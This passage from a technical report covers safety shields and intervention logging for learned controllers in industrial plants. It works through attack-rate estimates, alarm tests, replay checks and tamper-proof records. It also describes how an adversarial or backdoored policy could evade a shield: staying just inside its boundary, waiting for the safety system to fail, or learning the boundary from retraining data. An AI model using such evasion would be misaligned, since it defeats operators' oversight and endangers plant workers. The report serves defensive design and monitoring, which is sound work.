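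Tantawy and colleagues gave each step of an attack a probability, often a round one such as 0.1 or 0.5, based on their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities. They say that researchers dispute such figures and that theirs are for illustration. Yet the result is extremely sensitive to them. If the chance of a successful direct attack were 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the same formula would give a required factor of about 1,400, and at 0.5% no SIF could meet the target, however reliable its hardware. Nobody can estimate an attack's chance of success to a tenth of a percentage point. Tantawy and colleagues advise keeping the design well away from the region where small changes matter so much. This is sound advice, but an owner needs a rough idea of the true probability to know where that region is.

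They also discuss the objection that the frequency of attacks may be impossible to estimate. For insiders, they suggest estimating it from the number of employees with access and their hours. For outsiders, they accept that the rate can't be estimated accurately and propose a probability distribution that reflects, for example, how well known the company is. Engineers who are reluctant to pick a value can vary it and see how much the result changes.

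### Refusing to assign a frequency

Consequence-driven engineering and Security PHA Review avoid estimating the probability of failure under attack. Consequence-driven engineering assumes that the intruder gets in, and Security PHA Review only identifies what is hackable.

There are good reasons not to assign a probability to failure under attack. A valve's failure rate changes slowly, and engineers can measure it on thousands of similar valves. An attack rate depends on who has a motive this year and what tools they have, and a single new generation of AI models can change those tools, as the AISI tests showed. The problem is worse for a learned controller because any hidden trigger in its policy is present in every copy. A hundred plants running that policy therefore do not provide a hundred independent observations.

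Cyber LOPA has a further weakness against an adversarial policy. It includes an attacker who disables the SIS, but not one who waits for the SIS to fail physically, because it multiplies attacks by the average chance that the SIS has already failed that way.

Refusing to give a probability of failure under attack also has a drawback. A test of whether an SIS can be hacked gives the same result for one that intruders could enter in an afternoon and one that would take them two years, so it cannot show whether money spent on the second was well spent. An IEC 62443 security level grades the defences, but there is no accepted way to convert it into a risk reduction factor.

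Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two approaches on one plant, but the hazard study for the Qatar reactor allows a rough one. Its safeguard against the overflow is a dike, a wall that holds the spill. A wall can't be hacked, so analysts using Security PHA Review could set the overflow aside, while Cyber LOPA more than quadruples the required factor. The same study lists a runaway reaction that could kill ten or more people and has no safeguards. Analysts using Security PHA Review would go straight to that case and look for a physical safeguard. Cyber LOPA could handle it as well, but the published example works through only the overflow. On this reactor, testing whether safeguards can be hacked gives the better priorities, provided somebody checks the wall. At Buncefield the walls around the tanks leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them, and they could not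 have stopped the vapour in any case.

An owner who doesn't know the attack rate can still calculate how rare attacks would have to be for the tank to meet its target. If an adversarial policy has no information about the SIS, its one demand causes an overflow with probability 0.02. The tank then meets its target only if such a demand comes less than once in 0.02 ÷ 0.0002 = 100 years, even if nothing else can cause an overflow. If the policy can tell when the SIF is down and waits until then, the demand has to come less than once in 5,000 years. Operating records could not support either figure for a new policy. But waiting makes an attack 50 times as likely to cause an overflow, whatever the attack rate, and that is enough to justify hiding the SIS's condition from the policy and wiring the bypass switch to disconnect the controller.

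## What intervention records reveal about a controller

Operating records may show that a controller has started to misbehave, though they cannot show how often attacks will come. The fourth disagreement about shields is over how far to trust the records to detect misbehavior. A functional safety engineer would treat an intervention much like a demand and investigate if interventions became more frequent. Runtime-assurance researchers mostly treat interventions as something to minimize. Security engineers expect an adversary to avoid them, since a policy that stays inside the shield's boundary triggers none. The records are probably worth keeping to detect unintended faults, but they are a weak way to detect an attacker.

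### What to record

At each decision, the tank's shield could store a row like this one:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:12:06 | Match the row with alarms and maintenance |
| State | Level 9.19 m, rising at 0.1 m/min | Find the situations in which interventions cluster |
| Proposed command | Inlet 80% open | Judge the policy |
| Command sent | Inlet closed | Measure the correction |
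| Margin | Expected peak 9.34 m, 0.16 m below the SIS trip | Spot a trend before it causes a trip |
| Versions | Policy 14, shield 3 | Compare behaviour before and after a change |
| SIS status | In service | Find interventions during a bypass |

Logging one row every six seconds produces about 5.3 million rows a year, or perhaps a gigabyte, so the owner can easily store the permitted commands as well as the blocked ones.

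The proposed command matters because a filter can hide a bad policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, tested this on simulated building heating. A barrier filter corrected each command, then a second guard blocked unusual combinations of heating settings. With both layers on, one neural network used an average of 586 kWh and would have seemed ordinary to anyone who looked only at the executed commands. With the guard off, the same network chose settings that used 2.6 million kWh. Wang also recommends logging each layer's correction separately. For another network, the guard made 85% of the total correction, so crediting the barrier filter would have been a mistake.

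Clusters of interventions often point to a cause. If most interventions come within an hour of a change in the upstream feed, the training simulator probably modelled that change badly. The size of the correction also helps separate routine interventions, such as trimming the inflow slightly, from unusual ones, such as blocking a request for full inflow at 9.19 m.

The margin can reveal a failing valve. In the row above, the level should rise 0.15 m while the inlet valve closes. If the valve now takes 2 minutes to close instead of 1.5, the level rises 0.20 m and peaks at 9.39 m. The SIS does not trip, but the extra 5 cm gives engineers a reason to repair the valve before the SIS trips.

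### A test for the rate

Suppose the tank normally has two interventions a week, and they occur independently. The number in a week then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seven or more is

1 − e⁻² × (2⁰/0! + 2¹/1! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

An alarm set at seven interventions a week would therefore go off by chance about once every 220 weeks, or about every four years. If the rate rises to five a week, the chance of seven or more in any week is 0.24, and the alarm takes about four weeks on average to go off.

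This test can miss a run of moderately bad weeks. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test can detect one by keeping a running total. Each week, the software adds the number of interventions to the previous total and subtracts 3, a value between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 6. Four weeks with 4, 5, 4 and 5 interventions give totals of 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week, although no week reached seven interventions.

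| Test | False alarms at 2 a week | Average delay at 4 a week | Average delay at 5 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more in one week | One in 4 years | 9 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| Cumulative sum | One in 8 years | 6.2 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

The cumulative sum is better in every column, and its advantage is larger for the smaller rise. But both tests are far too slow to stop an attack, which may need only one command. Some single events, such as a request for full inflow close to the limit, should therefore alert an operator immediately.

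The false alarm rates in the table are correct only if interventions are independent, which they often aren't. If each disturbance causes a burst of three interventions, and the average is still two interventions a week, the simple test gives a false alarm about every 33 weeks instead of every four years. Counting each burst as one intervention mostly solves this. Action filters need this rule anyway, because a filter that corrects every command for ten minutes would otherwise add 100 to the count.

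The normal rate is also uncertain at first. Twenty interventions in ten weeks are compatible with a true rate between about 1.2 and 3.1 a week. If the true rate were three a week, the simple alarm would go off by chance about every 30 weeks.

False alarms are still easier to measure than missed detections because engineers can estimate them from normal data, while representative attack data are lacking, as *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose an attacker compromises a controller like the tank's once in 50 years. Even if the simple test caught every compromise, only about one alarm in thirteen would be real, and operators may start to check alarms less carefully.

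### Demands that plants already count

Many plants already keep a similar but slower record. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice (RP) 754, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries*, sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The 2016 edition calls the third tier "Challenges to Safety Systems", and a demand on the SIS belongs there. The metrics guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety treats this tier as near misses. The current edition of RP 754 dates from August 2021. Inspectioneering explains that the first two tiers suit public reporting, while the third and fourth are for a site's own use.

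A shield normally intervenes before any demand on the SIS, so a site would probably have to define its own indicator for interventions. API says indicators should have a consistent definition and a minimum amount of data. A company could not compare two units if one counted every correction and the other counted each burst of corrections as one intervention.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to monitor not only the demand rate on each SIF but also the cause of each demand, and to analyse any difference between the expected and actual behaviour of the SIS, according to the clauses quoted in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019). The edition also made it mandatory to review the assumptions in the hazard study, but it doesn't specify how often, as *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) notes.

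Grone, who works for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, gives an example from a small refinery. The designers of a fired heater assumed that low fuel gas pressure would trip it about once in 30 years. After budget cuts, the refinery replaced a gas filter yearly instead of quarterly. The filter clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. At the assumed rate, the chance of that many trips in five years was about one in a million. Even two trips in two years would have had only a 0.2% chance. The trips were recorded and the SIS devices were tested regularly, but nobody compared the trips with the assumption until a safety audit. At the actual demand rate, the heater needed a SIL 3 function instead of SIL 1.

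The work is difficult partly because the data are in different places. A guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, lists maintenance systems, automatic shutdown reports and bypass logs among the sources. Lundteigen and Kvam (2025) describe a Norwegian method that automates much of the work, including follow-up of the demand rate.

A working shield makes SIS demands less useful as a warning signal because it makes them rarer. If the shield achieves the full risk reduction credited to it, the tank's SIS faces a demand about once in a hundred years. Even if that rate rose fivefold, the average wait for a demand would be 20 years. If interventions rose in the same proportion, from two to ten a week, either test in the table would probably detect the increase within two weeks. An owner who relies on a shield therefore needs its intervention record to check the demand rate assumed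 for the SIS.

### Finding the cause

Interventions can rise without the controller having got worse. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) trained five policies to steer a simulated vehicle to a goal past ten obstacles. They then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration, and ran each policy 100 times in each configuration. With a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before or more often.

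Heavier vehicles and weaker brakes were the more dangerous changes. When the researchers did not update the shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles because the shield still used the old braking distance. An outdated shield checks commands against a false model, so it can let dangerous commands through while its intervention count looks normal. Updating the shield stopped the collisions. With weak brakes, the update also increased the number of interventions, so in that case more interventions were a sign of a correct shield.

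Engineers can narrow down the cause by combining the record with other evidence:

| Cause | Likely pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, as the plant slowly moves away from the training data | A gradual rise, mostly small corrections | Compare recent inputs with the training data |
| Sensor fault | A sudden change in one measurement's pattern | Compare with a different type of gauge |
| Process change | A step on the date of a repair or a new feed | Compare predicted with measured levels |
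| Compromise | Commands that the tested policy would not give | Replay the inputs through the signed policy |

A sensor fault can change the intervention count in either direction. If the transmitter reads 0.2 m high, the shield switches at a true level of 8.98 m and interventions increase. If it reads 0.2 m low, interventions decrease, which looks like an improvement, so the test should also cover unusually quiet periods. At an average of two interventions a week, the probability of three weeks without one would be only 0.25%, which is low enough to justify checking the transmitter.

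It also helps to look at both how much the shield restricts the controller and how well the system performs. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's network-defence games, changing the network moved the defender's results by 50 to 58%, but moved the freedom the shield left the defender by at most 2%. Changing the safety specification moved that freedom by 14 to 36%. On a plant, a similar comparison might distinguish a change in operating conditions from an edit to the shield's limits.

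Replay is the strongest check for tampering. A separate computer runs the signed copy of the policy on the recorded inputs and compares its commands with those the shield received. If the policy is deterministic, the two sets of commands should agree apart from rounding. Otherwise, the record also has to include the policy's random numbers and any internal memory. A mismatch shows that something other than the tested policy sent the command, whether because of altered weights, a hijacked computer or the wrong version after a repair.

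Replaying inputs through the signed copy cannot reveal a trigger planted before signing, because that copy contains it too. Engineers can also replay the inputs through an earlier policy version. If the trigger entered during the latest retraining, the two versions should issue different commands when it appears in the inputs. But retraining is supposed to change some commands, so an engineer must judge whether each difference makes sense for the process. A simple mathematical model of the tank can serve as a third reference, since it would show that requesting more inflow at a high level has no purpose.

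The record alone often cannot establish intent, because a single request for full inflow at 9.19 m looks the same whether a hidden trigger or an unfamiliar combination of readings caused it. The learned controller should stay out of service until somebody has found the reason, as after an SIS trip.

### When the shield does not intervene

An adversarial policy that was given the boundary or learned it can stay just inside it. On the tank, it could hold the level at 9.17 m for months without an intervention. This means a harmful policy may never propose a forbidden command. Storing the margins of permitted commands is a partial defence, because they show any unexplained tendency to operate close to the limit. A policy that behaves normally until a trigger appears shows no such trend beforehand.

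Few or small corrections can also be misleading when there is no adversary. One of Wang's experiments trained a network to rely less on its safety layers. The total correction fell from 0.590 to 0.229, but comfort-limit violations in the executed commands roughly tripled, from 0.050 to 0.159. A manager who used correction size as a safety score would have recorded a large improvement. False measurements can also keep a filter from intervening, as *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) demonstrates in simulation.

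Another signal is whether the filter's own fallback is still reliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a learned filter that checks how uncertain its model is about the result of the backup action. If even that result is too uncertain, the system should stop and request human help. This check detects when the filter has become unreliable, which a count of interventions may miss.

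Stolz and colleagues treat the intervention rate as a possible sign that policy and shield no longer fit together, but give no detection or false alarm rates for it. They found the median reward more informative in most cases. Most published detection rates are for programs that monitor the policy's behaviour directly. *TMT* (2026) reports a test on a real robot arm whose policy contained a planted trigger. The detector learned from normal runs of two tasks, then caught every malicious run of two other tasks and rejected no normal ones. Each test task had 30 runs. Even 60 normal runs without a false alarm would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a false alarm rate above about 5% per run.

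*PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) take a similar approach to policies trained by reinforcement learning, looking for departures from normal behaviour without needing to know the trigger. PolicyGuard flags individual time steps without access to the policy's internals, so it would suit an owner whose vendor keeps the model secret.

Ordinary failures can be much harder to detect. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested warning scores for a robot policy whose view was partly blocked. When the monitor did not interfere, the scores reached 0.59 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector in *TMT* reached 1 on the same scale. The planted behaviour was probably easier to find because it differed sharply from the arm's normal task. An adversary in an industrial plant might choose something less obvious.

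Published results can also overstate how well a detector would work in a plant. *SRLR* (2025) recovers a controller's logic from its behaviour and uses it to detect tampering, with tests on grid frequency control and a water treatment testbed. As is common in the field, the evaluation tests every alarm threshold and reports the best result, but a plant has to choose its threshold before an attack. One of the scoring methods also counts a whole attack as detected if a single alarm goes off at any point during it, although an alarm near the end may be too late. Before relying on such a detector, the owner should fix the threshold on one set of data and measure errors and delays on another.

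### Keeping the record out of the policy's reach

An intervention record is useful evidence only if neither the learned controller nor anyone who compromises it can change the record. The shield's computer should write the record from the shield's own measurements and send it to separate storage. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. For data that leave the plant network, they suggest one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores where staff can check the data. One-way hardware lets the shield send records out without letting anyone on the receiving side send data back.

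Numbering the rows makes deletions detectable. Because the tank's shield writes a row every six seconds, a longer gap between rows also shows that the shield or the link has stopped. If the system logged only interventions, its log would look the same on a day without interventions as on a day when it was disconnected.

The policy should not be able to read the intervention record either, because rows that combine the margin with the SIS status would give an adversarial policy the information that the owner has tried to withhold from it.

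Retraining can undo this separation. Owners will want to train on interventions because these record real examples of the policy's worst commands, and if the policy is erroneous, there is good reason to do so. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter can lead to the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy as little as possible. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained with the filter they later use learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. Neural Simplex also penalises commands that would have triggered the switch.

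Each intervention records a state and a command that the shield rejected in that state, so together the records show where the shield's boundary lies. If training penalises only interventions, a policy can avoid the penalty by stopping 1 cm short of that boundary. Interventions on the tank might then fall from two a week to almost none, even though the level spends more time near the limit. An adversarial policy trained this way would also be less likely to reveal itself by crossing the boundary.

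Engineers can reduce this risk by penalising the approach to the hazard itself, starting well below the shield's boundary. They can leave the SIS status and exact margins out of the training data, and reserve some of the record for testing. They can then use Wang's method of switching off a protective layer in simulation to check whether the new policy proposes safer commands or still depends on correction. The retrained version needs a new baseline, because two interventions a week was normal only for the old version.
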